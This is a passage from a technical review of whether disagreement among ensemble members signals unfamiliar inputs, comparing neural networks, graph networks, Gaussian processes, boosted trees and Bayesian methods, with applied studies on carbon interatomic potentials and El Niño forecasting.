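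Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them in seven ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, their disagreement on images of house numbers fell towards zero. The AUROC for using this disagreement to separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images also fell, though only modestly.

The fall in disagreement follows from the proof, but at least part of the fall in AUROC needs another explanation. If σ² is the variance of a predicted probability between networks, the expected variance between the averages of S groups of M networks is (1 − 1/S)σ²/M. This is 23σ²/24 for 24 × 1 and σ²/24 for 2 × 12, which is 23 times smaller. That factor is the same for every image, so by itself it would not change the ranking of images. But estimating disagreement from two predictions, as the 2 × 12 arrangement does, is much noisier than estimating it from 24. Varying the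 size of the groups while keeping their number constant would separate the effect of larger groups from the effect of fewer groups.

### Wider networks, less disagreement

Kirsch's implicit ensembling hypothesis is that a large network itself works like an ensemble. Its layers add up the outputs of many units, and some of those units may act like separate models whose differences cancel before the output. An ensemble of large networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree for the reason given in the proof.

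Kirsch repeated Fellaji and Pennerath's MNIST experiment to test whether disagreement shrinks with width. The narrowest network had two hidden layers with 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many in each. At each width, Kirsch tested how well an ensemble of ten networks could distinguish digits from pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

| Width | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUROC of disagreement |
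|---|---|---|---|
| × 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| × 4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| × 8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| × 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| × 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

As the networks widened, disagreement on clothing fell by half, while accuracy on digits stayed between 98% and 99%. Detection still improved slightly because disagreement on digits fell even more. Disagreement was about 6 times as high on clothing as on digits in the narrowest networks and 11 times as high in the widest.

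Users still have to choose a new alarm threshold for each width, as the random-feature theory implied. For example, the average disagreement on clothing is above a threshold of 0.15 in the narrowest ensemble but below it in the widest.

The results in the table are also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of implicit ensembling, in which a network 128 times as wide contains 128 times as many independent models. Disagreement should then fall by a factor of roughly 128, but it fell by a factor of four on digits and two on clothing, and on clothing it stopped falling at a width of 32. The models inside the network could be strongly correlated, or their number could grow more slowly than the width. But the levelling-off also fits the infinite-width theory, which doesn't assume that a network contains smaller models. In that theory, disagreement falls only partway because one part of the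 variance shrinks with width while the differences between the initial functions remain.

### Recovering disagreement from one network

If large networks do contain many models, it should be possible to separate those models. Kirsch tried this with one MNIST network, 64 times as wide as the narrowest. He left its weights unchanged and trained ten masks, each keeping some rows and columns of the weight matrices and removing the rest. The training favored masks that classified digits correctly and differed from each other.

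The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width. Their disagreement also separated digits from clothing about as well as that of a much narrower ensemble. But the entropy of the original network's prediction separated the two better than the extracted ensemble's total uncertainty did.

It is also hard to tell whether this disagreement existed in the original network or resulted from the extraction. The training procedure was explicitly designed to produce masks that differ, and a very wide network contains a huge number of possible sub-networks. Ten of them could classify digits well and disagree on other inputs even if the original network did not average these ten, or any similar set, to make its predictions.

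Kirsch's other method needs no training. Many image networks compute features for each region of a picture, average them, and apply a final linear layer. The last two steps give the same result in either order, so the network's logits are exactly the average of the regions' logits. Removing the averaging step turns one network into an ensemble with a member for each region, or for each block of neighbouring regions.

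He applied this to four networks pre-trained on ImageNet and tested how well uncertainty identified the images each network was likely to misclassify in ImageNetV2, a newer collection with the same classes. Disagreement between 49 regions tracked accuracy somewhat better than the network's entropy did for a ResNet-152, but slightly worse for a ResNeXt. For MaxViT, which combines convolutions with a transformer's attention mechanism, ordinary disagreement was also worse than entropy, and a version that gave more weight to some regions was about equal to it.

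In this method, each member's prediction depends mainly on a different part of the image. If an image has a dog in one corner and a bicycle in another, the members can disagree even when the network recognises both objects correctly. Such disagreement may help identify difficult images, but it differs from disagreement between separately trained networks that each process the whole image. The test also contained no unfamiliar classes, so it provides no evidence about OOD detection.

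Kirsch proposes implicit ensembling as a possible explanation and accepts that others may fit the same observations. The proof for sub-ensembles is sound, and the decline in disagreement for the small networks on MNIST is well measured, but the link between the two is still a hypothesis. A stronger test would measure the hidden models' predictions without training them to differ, then check whether their number and correlation predict how much disagreement remains at each width.

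## How graph networks, Gaussian processes and decision trees compare

Researchers have tested ensemble disagreement mostly on image networks. Graph networks, Gaussian processes and decision trees behave quite differently away from their training data, and only some of these behaviors make ensemble members disagree there.

### An ensemble that lost to a constant

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links, called edges. Road networks and molecules are common examples. Each layer of a graph neural network updates a node's features using its current features and those of its neighbours, a process called message passing.

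Vieira and colleagues tested deep ensembles of such networks on eight datasets. The ensembles failed worst on PEMS, a road network where the task is to predict the traffic speed at places without a measurement. The nodes have no informative features, so the networks received the known speeds as inputs. The table gives the NLL and the root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures only the accuracy of the predicted mean.

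| Method | NLL | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant Gaussian fitted to the training labels | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five graph networks | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The constant Gaussian is the OCS for this loss, so the ensemble had a worse NLL than a model that ignores the input. The ensemble's predicted speeds were more accurate than the constant's, so its worse NLL came from its uncertainty estimates. The NLL gap of 1.02 means that the ensemble assigned a typical measured speed about 36% of the probability density that the constant Gaussian did.

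The single network predicted variances that were much too small. The ensemble's members barely disagreed, so combining them did not widen the forecast enough to correct this. The ensemble's uncertainty was low across the whole map and sometimes peaked at nodes with a measurement, where it should have been lowest. The Gaussian process's uncertainty increased away from the measurements.

All the nodes in PEMS belong to one road network, so it does not test distribution shift. It also favours the Gaussian process, since speeds vary smoothly along roads and there are no other features to learn from. The Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over its weights, beat the constant by less than the standard deviation between runs. But it did far better than the ensemble, so the ensemble's failure is not common to all graph networks.

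### Small gains on other graphs

On the other seven datasets, the ensembles beat the constant but hardly improved on a single network. Vieira and colleagues measured the improvement as exp(NLL of one network − NLL of the ensemble), the factor by which the ensemble raises the likelihood of the test labels. The gain was about 1% or less in classification and typically about 5% in regression. Earlier studies, mostly on images, had found roughly 20%. The largest gain was about 14%, with a wide margin of error. It came on Chameleon, a graph where linked nodes often have different labels. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results as ensembles of five.

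To find out why the ensemble did better in regression, the researchers kept its mean prediction but replaced its variance with that of one randomly chosen member. The NLL hardly changed on two of three datasets, so the ensemble's gain came from a slightly more accurate mean. On two datasets, its calibration was worse than a single network's.

The same held under distribution shift. Vieira and colleagues sorted the nodes of two datasets by how densely each node's neighbours are linked to each other, then trained on the nodes with the sparsest neighbourhoods and tested on those with the densest. On Artnetviews, a regression dataset, the ensemble explained 36% of the variance, compared with 60% in the ordinary test. On Tolokers2, a classification dataset, its average precision was 0.47, compared with 0.62. The ensemble's gain over one network stayed below 3% on Artnetviews and below 1% on Tolokers2.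 The split changes the shape of the graph around a node, so the results give little evidence about shifts in the node's own features.

The members had different weights even though they made similar predictions. When the researchers averaged the weights of several members into one network, that network generally performed worse than a single member. Averaging would also fail if the members were the same network with its neurons in a different order, so this test cannot measure how much the members differ beyond the order of their neurons.

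### Why smoothness limits disagreement

Vieira and colleagues partly explain this with a theorem about tasks with one prediction per node. They call the nodes with training labels anchors. All ensemble members fit the labels at the anchors, so they agree there. If each member's predictions also change little from one node to the next, the members cannot disagree much at the nodes between anchors.

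The theorem measures smoothness by the Dirichlet energy, the sum of (fᵢ − fⱼ)² over all edges, where fᵢ is the prediction at node i. Let V be the variance of the predictions between training runs, summed over all nodes. If the members fit the anchors exactly, then

V ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

The energy budget ρ is an upper limit on the average Dirichlet energy of a trained member. E_min is the lowest energy of any function that passes through the training labels. The members' deviations from their mean can have an average energy of at most ρ − E_min. The number λ measures how well the graph connects the other nodes to the anchors. It is small when some nodes are far from every anchor or connected to them only through a bottleneck. Formally, it is the smallest energy of any function that is zero at the anchors and whose squared values sum to 1.

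For example, take three nodes in a row, with labels 0 and 2 at the ends and no label in the middle. The smoothest function is 1 in the middle and has an energy of 1 + 1 = 2. If a member predicts 1 + d there, its energy is 2 + 2d². With a budget of 2.5, the average of d² can be at most 0.25. The formula gives the same answer with λ = 2, since (2.5 − 2)/2 = 0.25. With nine unlabelled nodes between the anchors, λ falls to about 0.098, and the same spare energy of 0.5 allows a total variance of about 5.1, or 0.57 per node.

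Networks rarely fit their labels exactly, so the full theorem allows for an average squared error of up to ε² at each anchor:

V ≤ inf over α > 0 of (ρ − E_min + α|S|ε²) / λ_α

Here E_min is the lowest energy of any function that fits the labels to within ε, |S| is the number of anchors, and α is the weight on errors at the anchors. In λ_α, functions may be nonzero at the anchors, but α times their squared values there is added to the energy. A poor fit loosens the bound because members can then differ at the anchors too.

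The researchers illustrated the argument on a path of 100 nodes. Ordinary networks that ignore the graph fitted the anchors, but between the anchors their differences varied freely from node to node. The differences between graph networks varied smoothly along the path, and deeper graph networks, which smooth more, barely disagreed.

An earlier result by Cai and Wang suggests why ρ may be small. In a graph network with ReLUs and no biases, each layer multiplies the upper bound on the energy of the features by s·c. The factor c depends on the graph and is below 1, while s is an upper bound on the squared operator norms of the weight matrices. If s·c is below 1, the energy shrinks with depth, but training can make s large enough to prevent this.

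The theorem gives only an upper bound on disagreement, so disagreement can be low for other reasons. It does not cover the molecule datasets, where the network makes one prediction for a whole graph and disagreement was also low. It also does not explain why a Bayesian network with the same smoothing did better on PEMS.

This collapse differs from reversion because the members' predictions on PEMS still varied from place to place. The members agreed because each had spread the same measured speeds over the same roads. Full reversion would have raised the predicted variance to that of the labels, giving the ensemble an NLL of 1.37 instead of 2.39. Agreement without reversion is more dangerous because the members can keep their variances low.

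### Gaussian processes return to their prior

A Gaussian process does revert, and its formulas state exactly how. Suppose that the prior mean is zero. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give the mean and variance of the function at a new input x as

mean = kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

where y contains the training labels, K the prior covariances between training inputs, k those between x and the training inputs, σ² the variance of the noise, and I the identity matrix. The function k(x, x′) that gives the covariances is the kernel.

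A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs. The most common ones, such as the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, fall to zero with distance. Far from the data, every entry of k is close to zero, so the mean returns to the prior mean and the variance rises to the prior variance, k(x, x). A periodic kernel, though also stationary, does not decay with distance, and with a linear kernel the variance keeps growing.

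Users often shift the labels so that their average is zero. The prior mean then equals the mean of the OCS, so the Gaussian process's predictions approach that value as inputs get further from the training data, as Kang and colleagues observed in many networks. Unlike a network trained with squared error alone, the process also becomes less certain as this happens.

The Gaussian processes in an ensemble can nevertheless stop disagreeing. Suppose two processes share a squared exponential kernel and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Each has one training label, measured at the same input with a noise variance of 1. The label is 3 for the first process and 1 for the second. The table gives their predictions for the underlying function at growing distances from that input, in units of the kernel's length scale.

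| Distance | Means | Member uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.91 and 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.20 and 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00003 |

The two Gaussian processes agree most closely where they are most uncertain. An alarm based on their disagreement would therefore rank the most distant input as the safest. Total variance would work correctly as the basis for an alarm, since it rises from 0.75 to 1.00.

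The disagreement vanishes because each member's prediction is the mean of a posterior. If each member were a random function drawn from the posterior, the variance between members would equal the posterior variance and rise away from the data. The modified deep ensembles of He and colleagues use the same idea.

### Trees keep the value at the edge

A decision tree splits the input space into boxes, called leaves, by comparing single features to thresholds. In regression with squared error, each leaf predicts the average label of its training examples. The outermost leaves extend indefinitely, so the prediction beyond the data stays at the value it had at the edge.

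Suppose a tree learns y = x from points spread evenly between 0 and 10, and its last threshold is at 8. It predicts 9, the average label between 8 and 10, for every input above 8, whether x is 10 or 1,000, while the OCS is 5. Like a fully reverted network, a tree generally extrapolates with a constant, but the tree's constant depends on the direction in which the input leaves the data. The tree returns the OCS everywhere only if it makes no useful splits.

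A random forest averages many trees that differ in their training examples and in the features available for each split. If a second tree has its last threshold at 9, it predicts 9.5 for all larger inputs. The disagreement between the two trees is then 0.0625 at both x = 10 and x = 100, even though their average is wrong by 90.75 at x = 100. Because the spread stays constant with distance, it can't show how far an input is from the training data.

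Decision trees can, however, disagree on new combinations of familiar values. Suppose that in the training data all tall people are heavy and belong to class A, while all short people are light and belong to class B. One tree may split on height and another on weight, and both fit the data perfectly, but they give opposite predictions for a tall, light person.

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each to the remaining errors, and adds up their outputs. A sum of piecewise constant functions is also piecewise constant, so a boosted model extrapolates like a single tree. Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020), in *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, studied ensembles of entire boosted models, each trained with a different seed.

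The first test used two categorical features with nine values each. The training data left out a heart-shaped block of the 81 combinations and included 1,000 examples of every other combination. Disagreement among ten boosted models perfectly separated the missing combinations from the rest. On a second dataset, with continuous features arranged in spirals, the models also disagreed near the borders between classes, probably because they had placed their thresholds slightly differently. Beyond the edge of the data, the pattern at the edge continued outwards.

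### When boosted trees disagree

Malinin and colleagues then used 18 real datasets, taking OOD inputs from unrelated data, mostly a collection of songs. They used ensembles of ten models trained on random subsamples. On the eight classification datasets, disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.64 for total uncertainty. On the ten regression datasets, the averages were 0.79 and 0.70. Disagreement did at least as well as total uncertainty on all 18 datasets, whereas Xia and Bouganis had found that it was the worst score for networks trained on ImageNet.

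The two tests differ in difficulty as well as in the type of model. Rows from an unrelated dataset, with categories picked at random, contain combinations that no real record would have, which is where trees should disagree most. A gradual shift, such as prices rising past the last threshold, would be a harder test because the spread stops changing beyond that point. Even on the easier test, disagreement failed on Kin8nm, a dataset about the movement of a robot arm, where its AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

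Total uncertainty detected ordinary prediction errors better than disagreement did, and the ensembles detected them no better than a single boosted model. Disagreement was much smaller than member uncertainty in the synthetic tests, so it added little to the total.

A variant that needs less computation takes all its members from one boosted model by cutting the sequence of trees at ten different lengths. These members share most of their trees, which limits how much they can differ, as shared parts do in BatchEnsemble. On the regression datasets, their disagreement had an average AUROC of 0.56.

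A theorem in *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (Ustimenko, Beliakov and Prokhorenkova, 2022) connects boosted trees to the shared-prior example. With squared error, suitably randomised splits and regularisation, the boosted model approaches the posterior mean of a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on how often random trees put two inputs in the same leaf. Models with different seeds would therefore approach the same function, and in the limit an ensemble of them would not disagree at all.

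The remedy uses the same idea as the one for networks. Before training each member, Ustimenko and colleagues build a set of random trees with random leaf values. They subtract these trees' outputs from the labels, train a boosted model on the remainder, and add the outputs back to its predictions. In the limit, each member is a draw from the posterior, so the spread of their predictions estimates the posterior variance. On the same ten regression datasets, the AUROC of disagreement was higher than for ordinary boosted ensembles on seven, the same on one and lower on two, and the average rose from 0.79 to 0.82.

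Even the exact posterior variance would fail to identify some out-of-distribution inputs. The trees' thresholds all come from the training data, so an input beyond the last threshold falls in the same leaf as the nearest training examples in every tree. With a single feature, the posterior variance therefore stays at its value at the edge of the training data and never rises to the prior variance.

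### Bayesian networks and repulsive ensembles

Networks sampled from a Bayesian neural network's posterior serve as ensemble members. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is a slow sampling method, but it approaches the true posterior given enough samples. Mean-field variational inference is faster, but it treats the weights as independent Gaussians and tends to stay near one solution. Repulsive ensembles train their members together and penalize them for similar outputs.

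Haußmann and colleagues compared some of these methods on a curve with one input variable. They trained a variational Bayesian network, a repulsive ensemble, a Gaussian process and a network with conformal prediction, which sets the width of its prediction intervals from errors on held-out data. Inside the training range, the intervals of all four contained the true values about as often as they should. When the researchers included points outside the range, this was no longer true for any of them.

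The repulsion penalty in this method compares ensemble members on batches of training inputs. It can make members differ on those inputs, but it does not directly constrain their outputs elsewhere. Outside the training data, a Bayesian network's intervals depend mostly on its prior and on how the posterior is approximated, just as a Gaussian process's intervals depend on its kernel.

A second test used two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, with the points in a central square removed. The table gives average scores over ten seeds for test points from the same crescents. The standard deviations of the Brier scores are between 0.007 and 0.010.

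| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.060 | 0.052 |
| Repulsive ensemble of ten | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| Variational Bayesian network | 0.049 | 0.032 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.047 | 0.032 |

The advantage of repulsion over an ordinary ensemble is well within the variation between seeds, and familiar test points can't show how any method handles unfamiliar ones. The uncertainty maps are more informative about this. In the empty square, the variational network's uncertainty was mostly member uncertainty. Its sampled networks agreed that the classes were about equally likely there, even though the square contained no training points. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples most clearly separated uncertainty due to class overlap from uncertainty due to lack of data.

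*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested classifiers much further from the data. Its two classes form overlapping clouds around the origin of a plane, with most points within about 30 of the origin in one dataset and 20 in the other. The OOD inputs lay at distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000. The methods tested included dropout, which many people use as a low-compute approximation to a Bayesian network, and an ensemble with a loss designed to improve epistemic uncertainty. The study did not include variational networks, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or repulsive ensembles.

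With ReLU units, both of these methods and an ordinary ensemble gave one class a probability close to 1 on the distant inputs, with almost no spread, except in one case where the ordinary ensemble's members diverged. The theory of saturating classifiers allows both outcomes. The confident predictions may have been correct, because one class does dominate at large distances in both datasets. But the training data did not justify that confidence, because it contained no evidence about such distances.

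Replacing the ReLUs with tanh units, whose outputs are bounded, sometimes made the ensembles more uncertain on distant inputs without reducing accuracy. The effect was inconsistent across the datasets and amounts of training data.

The Gaussian process predicted about 0.5 with high uncertainty on the same inputs, as its prior implies. The high uncertainty depends on the prior variance, which the researchers' software fits to the training data. When they gave both classes the same distribution, the fitted variance shrank towards zero as they added data. The process still predicted about 0.5, but its uncertainty about that probability was close to zero everywhere, including far from the data. On the two main datasets, its uncertainty on distant inputs also fell as the training set grew, although the new examples came no closer to those inputs.

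### Distance and what the data determine

All of these methods treat distance from the data, in one form or another, as a reason for uncertainty. Rocha and colleagues built an experiment in which the answer to a distant question can be easier to determine than the answer to a closer one. The target is a wave that spreads out from the origin,

f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²)

The training set had 1,200 points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin, and the test queries lay at distances of 2.2 to 4. The function repeats each time x² + y² grows by 2π. For example, at a distance of 3 the sum is 9, and subtracting 2π gives 2.72, which lies between the training limits of 1 and 4.84, so anyone who knows the rule can work out the answer from the training range. At a distance of 2.5 the sum is 6.25, which is above the upper limit, and subtracting 2π takes it below the lower one. The training data and the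 rule determined the answers to 56.3% of the test queries.

An ensemble of six networks had an average error of 4.43 on these queries and 4.21 on the others. The true values all lie between −1 and 1, so a constant guess of 0 would have been off by at most 1. As on PEMS, the ensemble did worse than a model that ignores the input, this time because its predictions themselves were far off. The disagreement among its networks was only about a quarter of its error on both groups.

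A search over mathematical formulas, with sine among its building blocks, recovered the exact function from the same training points, with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶ on the determined queries. Without sine, the search returned a wrong formula, but the formula fit the training data poorly, so the failure was detectable.

The usual warning scores, distance to the nearest training point and ensemble disagreement, tended to be higher when the training data determined the answer to a query than when they did not. As detectors of queries with undetermined answers, the two scores had AUROCs of 0.31 and 0.33, respectively. The queries with determined answers happened to lie further from the training data on average.

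Rocha and colleagues call it a false alarm when a distance score flags a determined query. For a user of the ensemble, however, the alarm would be correct, because the ensemble was wrong on those queries too. The training data cover only about 61% of one period, so a model can't learn from them that the function repeats unless it already favours such functions. The experiment is good evidence that distance does not measure what the data determine under the right rule, but much weaker evidence that distance fails to predict the errors of a network that lacks the rule.

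In a related test the target was 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. At unseen distances, the disagreement between members of an ordinary ensemble was only 9% of the ensemble's error. Rocha and colleagues attribute this to the ReLU members extrapolating along similar straight lines. They also built an ensemble whose members receive r directly, so that rotating an input cannot change their output. This symmetry made the predictions reliable at unseen angles, where the error was 0.046, about the same as on familiar inputs. It did not do so at unseen distances, where the error was 4.88, twice that of the ordinary ensemble.

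### The families side by side

The table shows how each family typically behaves on unfamiliar inputs. "Spread" means the differences between members of an ensemble, or between sampled networks in the Bayesian case.

| Family | Where the mean goes | What the spread does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU networks, regression with few inputs | Along straight lines | Grows if slopes differ, but can lag far behind the error | Theory; wave and 1/r² tests by Rocha and colleagues |
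| ReLU networks, classification with few inputs | Usually to a probability near 0 or 1 | Usually vanishes, but stays high if members favour different classes | Theory; distant inputs tested by Grefsrud and colleagues |
| Graph networks | To a smooth continuation of nearby labels, not the OCS | Stays small | Eight datasets, two also under shift, and a bound for node tasks, by Vieira and colleagues |
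| Gaussian processes with common stationary kernels | To the prior mean | Vanishes between processes with the same prior, while each one's variance rises to the prior variance | Follows from the formulas |
| Random forests | To the values of outer leaves | Stays at its level at the edge, but can be high for new combinations of features | Follows from how trees are built |
| Boosted trees | To a sum of outer-leaf values | As for forests | AUROC of disagreement averaging 0.85 on 18 datasets, by Malinin and colleagues |
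| Bayesian networks | Depends on the prior and the approximation | Can be low in gaps in the data with a variational approximation | Two small tests by Haußmann and colleagues |
| Repulsive ensembles | Depends on the network and its training | Not reliable enough to keep intervals accurate outside the data | One-variable regression by Haußmann and colleagues |

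## Ensembles tested in science, engineering and medicine

Scientists and engineers who have tested ensembles on their own problems report mixed results. In several studies, ensemble members disagreed more as inputs became less familiar and errors grew. In a study of carbon crystals, disagreement rose at first, then levelled off or fell while errors kept growing.

### Predicting the energy of carbon crystals

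To simulate a material, researchers need the energy of each arrangement of atoms and the force on every atom. Density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method from quantum mechanics, gives both but is too slow for large systems. A neural interatomic potential is a network trained to reproduce its results. For each atom, the network takes a list of numbers that describes the positions of nearby atoms and outputs an energy. The total energy is the sum of these atomic energies, and the force on an atom is calculated from how the total changes when that atom moves.

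*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite, and single and double layers of graphene, the one-atom-thick sheets that make up graphite. Training used 90% of them. Most arrangements came from simulations of vibrating atoms at 300 to 900 kelvin. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 tanh units. They learned by minimising squared errors in energies and forces, and did not predict a variance.

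The researchers built four ensembles of 100 members each. The table gives root mean squared errors, in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), on the 10% of arrangements left out of training.

| Ensemble | How the members differ | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV per ångström) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Random resamples of the training data | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| Dropout | Different units switched off in one network | 6.3 | 5.6 |
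| Random initialisation | Different starting weights | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Snapshot | Versions of one network saved during training | 7.2 | 5.5 |

These errors are within the expected accuracy of DFT. On this familiar data, the average disagreement was about as large as the average error. But except in the bootstrap ensemble, the disagreement on individual arrangements was only weakly correlated with the error. The bootstrap members' force predictions differed too little. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that this is because many arrangements come from successive moments of one simulation, so resampling them changes little.

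### Compressing and stretching the crystals

The researchers then calculated the energy of perfect crystals at zero temperature, with the atoms spaced up to 10% closer together or farther apart than normal. The true energy is lowest at the normal spacing and rises on both sides. Every atom in a perfect diamond crystal has the same surroundings, so the predicted energy per atom is the network's output for a single input.

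For graphene and graphite, the predictions were accurate near the normal spacing, with the DFT values inside a band of one standard deviation. The predictions diverged from the DFT values under strong compression or stretching, and the band often widened too slowly to cover the error. The predictions for diamond were much worse, with most DFT values outside the band, and the predicted energy flattened under stretching when it should have risen.

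Kurniawan and colleagues looked for inputs unlike the training data by comparing the two along the two directions that account for 98% of the training data's variation. Strongly compressed graphene and graphite lay outside the training data. The perfect diamond crystals barely overlapped with it, even though diamond was one of the training materials.

As the crystals moved beyond the training data, disagreement first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. All four kinds of ensemble showed this pattern in all three materials. It appeared within the 10% range in diamond, but only when the researchers extended the range to 20% in graphene and graphite.

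A fall in disagreement is worse for a user than slow growth. Multiplying disagreement by a constant or lowering the alarm threshold could help if it only grew too slowly, but if it rises and then falls, an alarm might go off at moderate compression and stop at extreme compression, where the prediction is worse.

The researchers repeated the test with SchNet, a graph network for molecules and materials, trained to similar accuracy on the same data. The ensemble members were also overconfident outside the training data, and in some cases their disagreement levelled off. The smoothness bound on graph networks does not apply to SchNet, because it predicts one energy for a whole structure.

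### What could make disagreement fall

Kurniawan and colleagues tested whether disagreement is low under extreme compression because the networks' tanh units saturate. They examined the last hidden layer of the bootstrap ensemble for graphene at three lattice constants. Saturated units sit near their limits of −1 or 1, so further compression hardly changes the network's output. At 2.0 ångströms, nearly 20% below normal, the units were saturated and disagreement was low. At 2.3 ångströms, the units' outputs were more spread out and disagreement was higher. But the units were also saturated near the normal spacing, so saturation is not specific to unfamiliar inputs.

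Saturation also explains a plateau better than a fall. When every unit in the last layer is at 1 or −1, a member's output is its final bias plus or minus each of its last-layer weights. The output stops changing, but members have different weights, so their outputs can still differ. Standard SchNet uses an unbounded activation function, which suggests that a plateau can occur without tanh saturation. Retraining the original networks with another activation function would test this more directly, but the researchers leave that to future work.

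They offer two other explanations without testing them. The ensemble members may lack the information to produce meaningfully different predictions so far from the data, or disagreement may be the wrong kind of uncertainty to measure there.

Reversion to the OCS would also make disagreement fall as error grows. Kurniawan and colleagues did not measure the distance to the OCS, although this would be easy. A network that predicts the same energy for every atom predicts zero forces, whatever that energy is. The constant therefore affects only the energy part of the loss, so the OCS is the average energy per atom in the training data. Plotting this average alongside each member's energy curve would show whether the members approach it. The flattened curve for stretched diamond is consistent with partial reversion, but a curve can also flatten at an energy far from the OCS.

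In another of their experiments, raising the dropout rate from 10% made the members disagree more about diamond, which reduced their overconfidence when it was stretched but changed little when it was compressed. At 80%, the predicted energy was almost constant and the members hardly disagreed, because the network had lost too many units to learn the task properly. This result is therefore not evidence that a well-trained network reverts to a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs.

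### Other tests on atoms

Earlier comparisons had produced mixed results for ensembles of interatomic potentials. Kurniawan and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2023), who compared ensembles with several single-model methods and found that no method was consistently best.

Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*, reached a similar conclusion after training networks with 16,250 combinations of model type, element and settings. Their ensembles usually understated the force errors. Networks that predicted their own variance did well on common structures but greatly overstated the errors on some rare ones, such as liquid carbon. The ensembles' estimates were closer for those rare structures. The test structures were drawn at random from the same datasets as the training structures,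 so these results concern sparse data more than distribution shift.

A newer alternative measures distance from the training data directly. In *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) cluster each element's training atoms by the network's internal features. For a new atom, they calculate the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the cluster varies little. The extrapolation grade is this distance divided by a threshold near the upper end of the training distances, so a grade above 1 means the atom lies outside the usual training range.

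They compared this grade with the disagreement among three networks trained on 30,000 structures from a large materials database. The table gives rank correlations with the force errors on individual atoms. The distance grade in the table includes an average over neighbouring atoms, which improved its results.

| Test structures | Disagreement | Distance grade |
|---|---|---|
| Same database | 0.72 | 0.50 |
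| Different database | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The distance grade adds at most about 6% to the computing time of a simulation, while an ensemble of three roughly triples it. But the ensemble's disagreement ranked the errors better than the distance grade did, including on the unfamiliar structures.

Lysogorskiy and colleagues also compressed and stretched crystals of six elements other than carbon, over more extreme ranges than in the carbon study. When the crystals were compressed to below 80% of the normal distance between neighbouring atoms, the ensemble's disagreement about energy rose to at least 99 times its normal level for all six elements. When they were stretched to above 140% of that distance, it rose to at least 49 times its normal level.

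This is evidence against a general rule that interatomic models stop disagreeing on extreme inputs, but it doesn't directly contradict the carbon result. The reported increases are the highest values within each range, so disagreement may have fallen after its peak. The researchers also don't report how the energy error changed across each range.

Distance measures can fail too. One version of the grade ranked force errors better than the version the researchers chose, but it did not detect stretching in any of the six elements. As neighbouring atoms move out of the network's range, the features shrink towards zero, which lies inside the broad distribution of training features. The researchers fixed this by adding the length of the feature vector as a separate input to the distance calculation. Neither they nor Wimer and colleagues measured whether predictions approached the OCS.

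### El Niño in a warming climate

Disagreement worked better in a test with simulated climate change. El Niño and La Niña are the warm and cool phases of a recurring cycle in the tropical Pacific. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) trained networks to predict the state of this cycle up to 24 months ahead. The networks took in three months of maps of sea-surface temperature, ocean heat and wind stress, and gave a probability for each of four classes: El Niño, La Niña and two neutral states.

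The data came from many runs of one climate model, covering 1850 to 2100. McAfee and Barnes trained three ensembles of 100 networks on different periods (1850–1949, 1850–2024 and 1850–2098) and tested them all on 25 separate runs. They subtracted the average change across runs from the inputs, which removed the overall warming but left changes in the variability of the ocean and winds.

From about 2040, both disagreement and the members' average NLL rose. The networks' design and the test data were the same for all the ensembles, but the increases were larger in those trained only on earlier years than in the one trained on the whole period. Training on data from the future climate thus reduced both errors and disagreement in that climate, as one would expect if disagreement reflects missing data.

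Member uncertainty was a poor guide. It rose for forecasts up to about six months ahead but fell slightly for those more than about ten months ahead, even though those forecasts were also getting worse. Averaged over all forecast lengths, it barely changed. In the long-range forecasts, disagreement rose while member uncertainty fell, so disagreement added information, whereas comparisons on images had found that it adds little once member uncertainty is known.

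McAfee and Barnes did not look for reversion, but their results also give a rough measure of it. They defined the four classes to be equally common in 1850–1949, so for the ensemble trained on those years the OCS is about 25% for each class, with an entropy of 2 bits. The divergence of a prediction from this OCS is 2 bits minus the prediction's entropy. Member uncertainty fell in the long-range forecasts, so the members' predictions moved slightly away from the OCS on average. In the short-range forecasts they moved towards it, but not enough to stop disagreement from rising.

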